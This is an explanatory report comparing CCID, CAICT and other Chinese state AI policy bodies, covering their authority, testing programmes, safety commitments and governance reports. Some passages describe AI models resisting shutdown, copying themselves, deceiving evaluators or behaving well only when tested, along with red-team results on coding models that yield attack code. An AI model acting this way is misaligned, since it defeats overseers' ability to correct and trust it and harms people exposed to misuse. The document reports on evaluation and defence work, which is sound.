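# CCID Think Tank compared with CAICT and other Chinese state AI policy bodies

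## The bodies and the authorities behind them

The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID, 赛迪研究院) is a research, consulting, testing and media institution under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and regulates industry and telecoms. Its policy research arm is called CCID Think Tank (赛迪智库). Several other state bodies also work on AI policy. MIIT oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 信通院), which has its roots in telecoms, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI, 电子标准院). TC260, a national cybersecurity committee, writes AI standards, and a few university centres advise on law and policy.

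Together these bodies do much of the research, testing and drafting behind Chinese AI policy. None of them can issue regulations, so their work has to be understood alongside that of the authorities that can.

### Who makes the rules

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mapped the Chinese AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), after Washington and Beijing announced in May that they would open a government dialogue on AI. He cautions that outsiders find the bureaucracy's internal politics and turf wars very hard to understand, and that readers should treat parts of his account as informed speculation. Some dashed lines in his charts mark control that exists only on paper, and others mark control that exists only in practice.

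On this map, almost all of China's AI regulations come from a single tier made up of the ministries, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Communist Party's commissions sit above them. These higher bodies matter a great deal for direction and approval, and the State Council issued the major development plans of 2017 and 2025, but they do not usually specify in detail what companies must do.

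The CAC is the regulator and has led the drafting and enforcement of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also runs the mandatory registration of AI models and the testing that precedes their release, and serves as the office of a Party commission whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. For most of the past five years, its main concern was political. It focused on what models might say and whether they would upset existing controls on online content. Sheehan writes that in the last two years or so, the CAC and the bodies under it have also paid attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

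The NDRC, the country's economic planner, appears to coordinate AI policy, though its role is the least certain of those described here. The leadership apparently gave it the job after ChatGPT appeared but never announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm an account that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group across the ministries. Some public evidence fits the role. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations, and it leads the 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy. It has also begun to speak publicly about legislation. On 31 July 2026 its spokesman promised faster work on an AI law, according to the TMTPost news brief *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), and another of its officials repeated the promise in November. However, the justice minister had already spoken that spring of speeding up research on AI legislation, so the NDRC's announcements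 are consistent with a coordinating role but do not prove it.

MIIT handles industrial uses of AI and technical support. It co-signs the CAC's regulations and does a lot of the technical work that informs them, much of it through CAICT and industry standards bodies. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) covers an August 2026 press conference where vice minister Xin Guobin gave a fair picture of the ministry's interests. He discussed the standards, the use of AI in design, production and quality inspection, and cities that are trying out ethics reviews.

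The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on long-term direction and funds major projects. It wrote or steered much of China's early AI policy. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it has housed the office of the Party's science and technology commission, and its role in domestic AI regulation is now largely indirect. The ministry had promoted ethics reviews, but MIIT took the lead when the government turned them into a final regulation in 2025.

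Another authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, coordinates technical standards bodies across sectors, including 15 for international standards on AI applications, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

### What a public institution is

CCID and CAICT are public institutions (*shiye danwei*, 事业单位), a legal category with no close English equivalent. The State Council's *Provisional Regulations on the Registration of Public Institutions (Revision 2004)* define a public institution as a social service organisation set up for the public benefit by a state organ, or by another organisation using state assets, to work in fields such as education, science, culture and health. It is a legal person with its own name, premises, staff and sources of funding, and it must be able to bear civil liability independently.

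CCID can therefore earn money, but the regulations require it to spend lawful income on activities within its registered purposes. Any profit-making company it founds must keep separate accounts and register under company law. This arrangement lets CCID control a group of consulting and testing firms while remaining an arm of a ministry.

These institutions are legally independent, but the ministry still has authority over them. The national personnel regulations for these institutions, *事业单位人事管理条例*, put the supervising department in charge of personnel management. The institutions hire new staff through open recruitment and sign employment contracts with them, but higher authorities can appoint people to some posts directly. Each institution also reports every year to the authority that approved its creation.

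In 2005 the central office for public-sector staffing (中央编办) circulated implementing rules that give a long, open-ended list of what public institutions (事业单位) may do (*关于批转《事业单位登记管理暂行条例实施细则》的通知*, 2005). The list includes research, statistical surveys, testing and appraisal, certification, information, consulting and some supervisory work, but not issuing regulations.

The arrangement suits a ministry that needs more expertise than its own departments have. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), an entry on CAICT from a Stanford-based project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, gives several examples. CAICT was a key technical certifier in the 5G mobile equipment trials that MIIT oversaw, and its experts helped draft the Cybersecurity Law. Its white papers set out technical detail and the ministry's view of a field at a time when other parts of the party-state were competing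 to set the direction. In each case, CAICT supplies a test result, a draft or an argument, and others decide how to use it.

A test result can keep a product off the market. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that the Cybersecurity Law allows companies to sell listed network equipment and security products only after a qualified institution has certified them or they have met the requirements of security testing. The tester's power comes from the law and the official catalogue, so the tester would lose it if the authorities took the product off the list.

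### The institutes, the committee and the universities

In its 2025 recruitment notice for postdoctoral researchers (*中国电子信息产业发展研究院2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告*), CCID describes itself as a public institution directly under MIIT and gives 2000 as its founding year. It mainly provides industry research and advice to ministries, local governments and companies, and it also runs a testing business.

CAICT, also under MIIT, used to be the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and its technical certification work began in telecommunications. It now publishes white papers on most digital technologies and tests AI systems. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits it with a central role in national AI standard-setting, safety evaluations and corporate safety commitments.

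CESI is also called the Fourth Electronics Research Institute of MIIT, a name that reflects its origin in the electronics industry. It mainly produces standards. It compiled the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), a survey of existing and planned AI standards, with contributions from CAICT, several universities and dozens of companies, including Huawei, Microsoft (China) and IBM China. CCID is not listed as a contributor.

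The people who write standards for National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) work for other organisations, including the institutes just described. CAICT experts sit on TC260's working groups, CESI staff present its work on AI, and Ren Kui, a professor at Zhejiang University, helped to draft its standard on labelling AI-generated content. More than 900 experts from over 300 organisations attended its meetings in December 2024, according to *SESEC Observation on TC260 2nd Standards Week in 2024* (SESEC, 2024), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Foreign firms can also join. Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens belong to the AI working group that TC260 set up in 2026.

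Sources differ over who is in charge of TC260. SESEC says the CAC, the Standardization Administration of China and MIIT lead it jointly, while Sheehan places it under the CAC. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the committee's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy head of the CAC. The CAC also guided the drafting of TC260's best-known recent document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The official announcement, which Xinhua carried as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names only two of the organisations that took part, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

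CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, is another organisation under the CAC. It mainly coordinates responses to network attacks, and its AI work grew out of that role. It published version 2.0 of the same framework with TC260 in 2025.

The university centres answer to neither MIIT nor the CAC, and they offer expertise and proposals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is an important outside adviser to the State Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Legal scholars at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, discussed how to legislate on AI in a China Daily interview, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), and Zhejiang University proposed a draft AI law in October 2026. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, along with CAICT and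 CCID, as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which causes difficulty for anyone reading these bodies' documents in translation. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news outlet, explains that in the AI field, safety is about human control over AI, while security refers to matters such as content security and cybersecurity. English writers also use "safety" more widely, for any harm an AI system causes, and "security" for protection against attacks on it. Where a Chinese text does not separate the two, "safety/security" is the accurate translation.

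The choice between "security" and "safety" changes what a reader expects from a title. SESEC published an account of TC260's spring 2026 meetings on its website under the headline *TC260 Standards Week 2026: AI Security Takes Center Stage*. The downloadable version, SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), has "AI Safety Takes Center Stage" instead. A reader would expect the first to cover poisoned training data and stolen models and the second to cover systems that escape control, though both describe the same meetings.

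Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese term has moved towards the concerns of Western AI safety researchers. Sheehan argues that official uses of the term have begun to include existential risks, while China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about any supposed convergence. TC260's 2026 framework gives some support to both views. It describes models that refuse to shut down and models that deceive their evaluators, both clearly among the Western concerns. But the same chapter, titled "Inherent safety risks of AI" in the official English, also lists as a risk foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies, which the English title does not suggest.

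### From law to pledge

The documents these bodies help write differ widely in how binding they are, and a headline about new Chinese "AI rules" may refer to any of them.

Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest. China had no dedicated national AI law as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Older laws apply to AI, and a recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions it, but AI Safety in China found that the revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers. Institutes and scholars can only advise on laws.

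Departmental regulations come next. The CAC or a ministry issues them, often with other agencies co-signing, and companies must obey them. Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental regulations, and the main example is the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. MIIT's institutes can influence these regulations because their ministry co-signs them and supplies technical work.

Mandatory national standards (code GB) are also binding. They usually set out the technical details of a general duty. China's first mandatory standard for AI was TC260's labelling standard, which specifies how providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. SESEC expected it to affect every generative AI service in the country.

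Recommended national standards, which carry the code GB/T, are generally not mandatory, but Chambers calls them a good reference point for firms that have to comply with laws and regulations. But technical standards for testing models accompany the CAC's mandatory registration system, so a firm that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow them. Most of the influence of CESI and TC260 comes from formally voluntary standards that a regulator uses as its benchmark.

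Technical documents, such as TC260's governance frameworks and its 2025 practice guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, are not binding, but they can show which standards are coming. Sheehan reports that the list of risks in version 2.0 of the framework is now the roadmap for batches of new standards.

Voluntary pledges have the least legal force. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies signed AI safety/security commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads. According to China Media Project, the pledge proposed a testing system for model development. A company that breaks the pledge may lose face with its regulators, but the pledge itself gives them no penalty to impose.

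## CCID: industry analysis, advice to government and product testing

CCID mostly researches how sectors such as chips, software and AI are doing and how officials can help them. AI safety is a minor part of its work.

### Staff, companies and clients

CCID says in its 2025 recruitment notice that it has more than 2,600 staff and has served over 20 ministries and national agencies, 400 local governments and 5,000 companies since 2000. The client figures are cumulative, so they don't show how many clients CCID has now or how much they pay.

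CCID Think Tank has 19 institutes. CCID also runs the China Software Testing Center and controls 20 companies, including CCID Consulting (赛迪顾问). CCID staff do the day-to-day work of a national advisory committee on manufacturing strategy. Some CCID units have a second name as a ministry centre, such as the testing centre, which is also MIIT's promotion centre for software and integrated circuits.

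CCID's testing centre, the China Software Testing Center (中国软件评测中心), dates from 1990, ten years before CCID itself was founded. In an undated brochure, the centre reports having over 600 staff and eight laboratories, which test products including software, chips, robots and connected cars. Its listed services also cover AI chips and models. It reports more than 3,000 clients over three years, including 320 companies that each brought in sales of over a million yuan, and names State Grid, China Mobile, Tencent and Baidu as typical customers. CCID therefore has a substantial commercial testing business, though outsiders cannot tell what share of its income this provides.

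CCID's newspaper is *China Electronics News* (中国电子报). Its May 2026 masthead names Zhang Li, the head of CCID, as the paper's director and gives the CCID building as its address. In April, *China Electronics News* (2026) ran special coverage of CCID's own annual forum, where officials, investors and company founders spoke about "future industries", the official term for fields such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and humanoid robots. Some speakers had products to promote. Yang Jie reported in *从蓝图到现实* (2026) that a robotics founder said his industry would reach its "adolescence" that year, and that a biotech executive forecast rapid growth for the material her company makes.

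### Advising the ministry and selling to everyone else

This mixture of roles helps MIIT because people who test products and advise local governments learn things that officials in Beijing might otherwise hear late. It also helps CCID's sales, because clients are buying advice from an organisation that helps to write government plans. The testing centre says in its brochure that its data laboratory led the drafting of MIIT's five-year plan for the big data industry. The same laboratory sells data testing and advice on data governance.

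But it also creates conflicts of interest, and several appear in the December 2023 issue of CCID's in-house magazine. CCID runs a laboratory for AI applications and testing that MIIT has designated a key laboratory. That year the laboratory tested nine large language models, including one from the AI company iFlytek. CCID also used iFlytek's model in its research assistant, which was built on some 12,000 CCID reports. In December CCID announced a strategic partnership with iFlytek, and the laboratory gave the company a certificate naming it a core equipment supplier.

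The laboratory had also arranged for members of its academic committee to enter an MIIT competition for AI projects, and planned to help companies prepare applications for government programmes. So CCID was advising the ministry while helping organisations compete for the ministry's support. Zhang Li was also secretary-general of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and kept that post when the association chose new leaders in October 2023.

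None of this shows that CCID changed a test score or a recommendation to please a client. The testing centre holds national accreditations that it could lose by altering scores. A subtler bias seems more likely to deserve attention. Most of CCID's clients want their industries to grow, so it has little commercial reason to recommend restraint.

### The 2026 outlook

CCID's annual outlook is a good example of its AI analysis. CCID released the 2026 edition in December 2025, and Xinhua covered the main forecasts. On 13 January 2026 *China Electronics News* printed it as *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁*, under the byline of a CCID Think Tank research group. The group makes five judgements about the year ahead, describes four problems and offers four sets of recommendations.

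The group begins by predicting that China's AI industry will keep growing quickly. It quotes three market research firms, whose forecasts of annual growth range from 30.6% to 47.1%. The forecasts cover different periods, and the group does not choose between them.

On technology, it predicts that models will move beyond text towards the physical world. It emphasises world models, which simulate physical surroundings and could help robots and self-driving cars make decisions. It also expects models to get better at working out causes.

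The third judgement concerns supply. AI should account for more than 35% of China's computing power, Chinese chips should come into large-scale use for some purposes, and better Chinese-language and industry data should become available.

The group also expects companies to use more AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that half of the data teams at China's 500 largest companies would use agents to prepare and analyse data by 2026.

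Finally, it predicts that AI will spread from customer service into research, development and production. It cites over 30,000 smart factories and 515 million generative AI users in China as evidence of progress so far.

The problems are mostly commercial:

- Chinese companies have trouble getting advanced training chips and related cloud services, and they face hidden barriers abroad.
- Large models do worse than expected on complex tasks. Some medical and industrial uses need accuracy above 99.9%, which current models can't provide.
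- Good data is scarce. The group puts the Chinese share of a widely used training dataset at just 1.3%.
- Many AI businesses can't support themselves. Computing and data are expensive, customers aren't used to paying, and most application companies rely on one-off projects or subsidies.

To address these problems, the group recommends more research on algorithms and high-end chips, and a Chinese software ecosystem comparable to CUDA, the Nvidia platform that much AI development depends on. To improve the data supply, it proposes shared industry datasets, clearer property rights and "data trusts" that would let organisations pool their data. Its financial proposals include a strategic investment fund and support for Chinese AI frameworks and operating systems. To increase adoption, it suggests demonstration projects and more flexible pricing, such as subscriptions and charges based on use.

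The group mentions safety only once, in the passage on agents, where it writes that work on safety/security protection and ethics governance will continue. It gives no details and makes no recommendations on the subject.

The group gives invented drug doses and non-existent legal articles as examples of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. A wrong dose could hurt someone, but the group discusses hallucination as one reason why products fall short on complex tasks, alongside weak reasoning and poor fit with particular industries. None of its recommendations addresses hallucination directly.

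### CAICT's report on the same industry

A comparison with CAICT suggests that CCID's outlook doesn't omit safety simply because of its genre, even though an industry outlook doesn't have to cover it. In January 2026 CAICT published *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, a much longer report on the same industry. Both institutes describe world models, agents, domestic computing power, the shortage of good data and the spread of AI into factories. Both worry that companies struggle to turn trials into lasting businesses. Two of MIIT's own institutes therefore published surveys of largely the same topics within about a month of each other.

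CCID's group relies heavily on official statistics and outside research firms, while CAICT has a lot of its own test data. On the data shortage, for instance, CCID quotes a projection by the research group Epoch AI that high-quality data would run out in 2026. CAICT assessed datasets at several large state-owned companies and found repetition, missing details and material irrelevant to the intended use. It also monitored 11 platforms that offered the DeepSeek-R1 model, and found that the average share of successful requests rose from 87.01% in February 2025 to 99.36% in September. CCID's short list would be more useful to an official looking for measures to adopt, while a company choosing a supplier would learn more from CAICT.

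CAICT's report also has a full chapter on safety governance, which covers models that copy themselves, resist shutdown or deceive people. The chapter treats hallucination as a safety risk and cites the American lawyers whom a court fined after they submitted invented cases from ChatGPT. Elsewhere the report treats hallucination as a reliability problem, much as CCID does, but CCID does not connect it to governance.

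CCID's and CAICT's figures for the size of the industry seem to conflict because they have different dates. CAICT updated its estimate in August 2026, as Guangming Online reported in *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40%* (2026).

| Source | Period | Size of industry | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT figure in CCID's outlook | "As of September 2025" | Over 900 billion yuan | Over 5,300 |
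| CAICT, January 2026 | 2024 | Over 900 billion yuan | Not given |
| CAICT, January 2026 | 2025, forecast | Over 1.2 trillion yuan | Over 6,000 at year end |
| CAICT, August 2026, via Guangming Online | 2025, estimate | Over 1.2 trillion yuan | Over 6,600 in June 2026 |

CCID's 900 billion yuan could be the latest full-year total that MIIT had in September 2025, which would make it a 2024 figure that matches CAICT's. It could also cover the first nine months of 2025, since 900 billion is three quarters of 1.2 trillion. CCID's group does not say which. Either way, the two institutes agree, and quoting their numbers as rival estimates for 2025 would be a mistake.

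The definition is a bigger difficulty. Both institutes use the term "core" AI industry, but CCID's group does not define it. CAICT's August total includes infrastructure, models and applications. Applications make up 55% of it and models only 7%, so the total depends heavily on which products count as AI applications. In 2025 MIIT's technical committee for AI standards (MIIT/TC1) was still planning standards on the boundaries of the AI industry and on what qualifies as an AI company. Until everyone uses the same definitions, these totals are better for following broad growth than for precise comparisons.

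### Zhang Li's warning to local governments

CCID sometimes advises restraint. In June 2026, Zhang Li warned in *Shishi Baogao*, a Party journal, about local governments rushing into future industries. He pointed out that 19 provinces had published more than 30 documents on the subject, according to Trivium China's *MIIT think tank calls out herd behavior in future industries* (2026), which describes CCID as a key think tank on policy for these industries.

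In a survey of provincial plans from early 2026, *财经观察：开年"谋未来"*, Yang Xi described Beijing, Anhui and Shandong all backing both quantum technology and biomanufacturing. Shandong alone planned three pilot zones and six accelerator parks that year. If many provinces back the same industries, they may end up with duplicate factories and too few customers or skilled workers.

CCID had helped to create the excitement. It predicted in December 2025 that several future industries could move from technical breakthroughs to commercial production in 2026, and in May ten of its researchers presented ten emerging sectors of the "intelligent economy" in *China Electronics News*. CCID's past clients include more than 400 local governments, so it has a good view of the problem, and some of the officials Zhang was warning have probably paid for its advice. The warning therefore counts against the idea that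 CCID only tells its clients what they want to hear. Still, Zhang was concerned about wasteful investment, which is a standard worry for an industrial planner and has little to do with whether the technologies are dangerous.

### CCID's safety work

Much of CCID's safety work concerns machines and networks. Its testing centre tests robots for safety and reliability, assesses cybersecurity for companies and has worked on a state-funded platform for evaluating the safety of self-driving cars. These are established forms of product testing, in which the tester compares a device or system with a known requirement.

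The MIIT key laboratory's work was closer to what AI safety institutes do. In 2023 it wrote a specification for testing large language models, with more than 50 items under three headings: general ability, industry ability and safety/security. It tested the nine models against this specification and released a report at that year's World Computing Conference. The account in CCID's magazine contains no scores, so it doesn't show how the models did on safety or how much that heading counted.

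The laboratory also planned to "explore" safety governance by developing tests and datasets for bias, privacy, copyright, harmful persuasion, legal and moral requirements, and effects on physical and mental health. The list covers real harms but omits dangerous capabilities and loss of human control. None of the four research projects that the laboratory announced for 2024 was about safety. They dealt with carbon data, State Grid's customer service, AI in finance, and knowledge retrieval.

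Later CCID documents show a similar range. In slides on general-purpose AI from April 2025, CCID's electronic information institute (2025) called ethics and safety a major challenge for global governance and mentioned privacy, intellectual property, discrimination and legal liability, but did not discuss severe risks. CCID's recruitment notice that year advertised a cybersecurity post covering AI safety/security, computing networks, infrastructure for low-flying aircraft and datasets, and another post covering algorithm governance and ethics. The advertisements show that CCID wanted researchers in these areas, but not what those researchers produced. CCID's membership of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is weak evidence of work on safety.

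*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a review of open sources by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, does not shortlist CCID among the government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. The shortlist consists of CAICT, TC260, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. CCID is also absent from the longer list of candidates.

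The reviewers included an MIIT key laboratory for AI evaluation that CAICT manages, but they may have missed the one CCID also had by then. That laboratory and the safety section in its model tests would have justified at least a short entry. CCID had also made its work hard to judge by describing it in a staff magazine without giving results.

But the reviewers used many Chinese sources, including CAICT's reports and posts on WeChat, so language doesn't explain the omission. They found that CAICT had been evaluating AI since 2018, had published on risks such as loss of control and led an industry alliance through which it could influence companies. CCID had run one round of model tests with a safety component and planned to do more. Its absence from the shortlist therefore seems to reflect mainly its limited work on safety. Poor visibility better explains its absence from the longer list.

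## CAICT: safety tests, company commitments and governance reports

CAICT has put far more of its effort into AI safety than CCID has. It was well placed to do so because it had experience testing telecoms equipment and, since 2018, AI. It also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretary-general is CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui.

CAICT cannot give companies orders, so it needs AIIA. Through the alliance, it can design tests with the companies that will take them and ask those companies to make promises. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led AIIA working groups that made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the recommendations became the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those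 are the CAC's regulations, so if he is right, CAICT's influence reaches well beyond its own ministry.

### How a company gets a certificate

CAICT starts by inviting companies to take part. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, described the first safety tests of 2026 in his translation newsletter, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests fall into five categories:

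- the internal safety/security of AI, including models that write code
- AI platforms, including those that companies use to develop large models
- AI applications, such as smartphones with AI features
- the use of AI for safety/security work, such as agents that automate it
- AI infrastructure, with a test of how much coding an AI system does autonomously.

The programme is broad, and much of it covers ordinary commercial products. CAICT recruits companies for tests unrelated to safety in a similar way to its safety tests. In 2026, it asked companies with AI marketing and customer service platforms to scan a QR code and register by 30 June.

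In November 2026 Shumei, a Chinese content-moderation company, announced that it had received the top grade in CAICT's first test of agent guardrails, which are programs that surround an AI agent and block dangerous inputs or actions. According to Shumei's *数美科技通过信通院智能体安全护栏能力评估，获评卓越级* (2026), CAICT used an AIIA standard with requirements in seven areas: inputs, decisions, actions, data and memory, outputs, system governance, and evaluation and improvement. The testers checked whether the product had the required functions and whether its protection worked.

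Earlier that month, the same company had passed a test of text, image, audio and video moderation in CAICT's second batch of 2026 safety evaluations. According to Shumei's *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测* (2026), CAICT built a dataset and tested six abilities: reviewing content, answering sensitive questions safely, blocking attacks, labelling and tracing AI-generated material, referring difficult cases to human reviewers, and letting a company adjust its own policies.

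CAICT has been quickly adding tests for agents. In April 2026 it began testing "skills", the packaged tools and services that agents call on, against 15 indicators with more than 70 detailed items, according to the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026). By July it had results from its first security assessment of agents for companies. 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026), which drew on material promoting the AI company Unisound, reported that Unisound was among those that passed.

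### The safety benchmark

CAICT also tests how dangerous AI models are. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark with AIIA in April 2024, and more than 30 organisations helped to start it. Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* that the original version included some questions Western safety researchers would recognise, with headings such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT now says the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, with three main headings: legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics.

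The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination. All 15 models tested made things up more than 10% of the time. Ding concluded that the benchmark's scope had shrunk, but he later corrected himself because he had missed detailed tests of models that write code.

CAICT had released those tests in July 2025. They covered 15 open-source models from three companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT used pieces of real open-source code to write malicious requests, which produced over 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. It then gave each model one of four ratings.

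| Rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT published the full results that November, and they were worrying. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced attack prompts, and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk from current ones. But the results show that CAICT can measure a serious form of misuse and is willing to publish results that reflect badly on important Chinese companies.

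CAICT's other concerns are more specific to China. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. CAICT has observed that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

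### Named winners and anonymous failures

Most of the results in CAICT's November 2025 report are anonymous. For example, CAICT found that attacks designed to induce harmful content raised the rate of such content by 200% in "a domestic reasoning large model" released that year. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also makes the results less useful to businesses choosing a model and means a bad result does little damage to a company's reputation.

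Most public information about the 2026 tests comes from companies that passed them and use the results in their marketing. Shumei called its guardrail grade authoritative national-level recognition and used the announcement to advertise its own conference in December. In its announcement about content moderation, Shumei recommended the product to companies choosing a guardrail. Neither announcement gives an attack success rate or the number of products that failed.

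A buyer can still use these certificates to confirm that somebody outside the company has checked its product. They are weak evidence of how safe Chinese AI is overall, because companies choose whether to enter and those that do badly have no reason to announce it. CAICT could fix much of this problem by publishing the number of entrants, the pass rate and the scores.

### What the companies promised

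On 24 December 2024, AIIA launched a set of safety commitments that CAICT had drafted. The 17 companies that first signed China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) were Alibaba, Baidu, Volcano Engine, Megvii, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group, 360, SenseTime, MiniMax, Tencent, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile. That is most of the country's leading AI developers. They made six promises:

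1. **Risk management.** Appoint someone to be responsible for safety, set up specialist teams, define "risk baselines" and manage risks throughout a model's life. Companies also promise appropriate precautions for open-source releases.
2. **Testing.** Have specialists attack models to find weaknesses before releasing or updating them, and check that large models are reliable in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
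3. **Data security.** Look for poisoned training data, encrypt business data and stop models from revealing trade secrets or private information.
4. **Infrastructure.** Monitor hardware and software, simulate attacks on them and prepare for emergencies.
5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may bring.
6. **Frontier research.** Study problems such as bias and uncontrollable behaviour in agents and robots, and share the findings.

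The commitments resemble those that international companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sometimes down to the wording. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to define thresholds for severe risks and decide what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure but no promise to withhold a model that falls below the company's baseline, so a company could keep all six promises and still release a model it knew to be dangerous. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show its support for AI.

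CAICT presented a new version of the pledge with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, CCID and others at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. This time the pledge came from the members of CnAISDA, the safety network that includes CAICT and CCID. CAICT's announcement highlights two additions. One is a seventh promise, to cooperate internationally on safety and help more people benefit from AI. The other is a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations.

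The rest is nearly identical, except that the sixth promise also lost some content. The 2024 version mentioned "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, along with bias and discrimination. The 2025 version omits all of these and concentrates on misuse. The new text is therefore stronger on people using AI to do harm but weaker on AI systems that people can't control.

DeepSeek signed the first round of commitments. It did not join the second, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), which gives no reason. Its absence does not by itself mean that it withdrew its earlier promises.

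### Have they kept their promises?

CAICT's commitments are voluntary, and the record of similar promises is discouraging. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, which all signed CAICT's pledge, had also signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. AI Frontiers found later that year that none of the three had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

CAICT followed up by asking signatories for information about their safety teams, evaluation datasets and other measures by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to the risk frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described this follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious about putting the commitments into practice. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices on a public website, covering how they organised their safety teams, managed risks, tested their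 own models with attacks and responded to emergencies.

This is progress on transparency, because published procedures give outsiders something to check. But the 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, an average of fewer than three each, for six broad commitments, and they chose what to disclose. In January 2026 CAICT proposed using test environments and third parties to verify that disclosures were true and that the measures worked. It presented this as future work, so the disclosure exercise had not yet shown that companies were keeping their commitments.

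By then, 22 companies had signed the original commitments. Even without penalties, the companies have some reason to take the commitments seriously, because earlier AIIA recommendations seem to have become regulations. If that happens again, a company that already has a safety team and a testing process will find it easier to comply.

### The January 2026 framework

CAICT gives its fullest advice to companies in *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. It calls its approach "two horizontals, three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the stages of developing, deploying and using an AI system. CAICT advises companies to have both rules for staff and technical protections at each stage.

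On the management side, companies should write down their procedures, bring together experts from different departments and audit the results. They should decide in advance which risks they will accept, and reassess a system whenever it changes significantly. CAICT has noticed that this can be hard in large companies, where AI safety often belongs to a single business department with little power over the others.

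Developers should first check where training data comes from and remove harmful material. They can then train the model on examples of safe and unsafe answers. Before release they should attack it, test it for hallucination and look for signs that it behaves well only when it detects a test. CAICT describes methods from Anthropic and its research partners that mislead a model about whether it is in training or in real use, to see if its behaviour changes.

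When a company deploys the model, it should secure the surrounding cloud servers, software and code. CAICT also proposes three layers of guardrails: simple filters for forbidden words, programs that recognise harmful intentions, and limits on what agents may do. Once people are using the system, the company should control access, label AI-generated content and monitor for incidents. For chatbots that could make users emotionally dependent, CAICT suggests tracking how long people use them and how attached they seem, then changing how the model responds.

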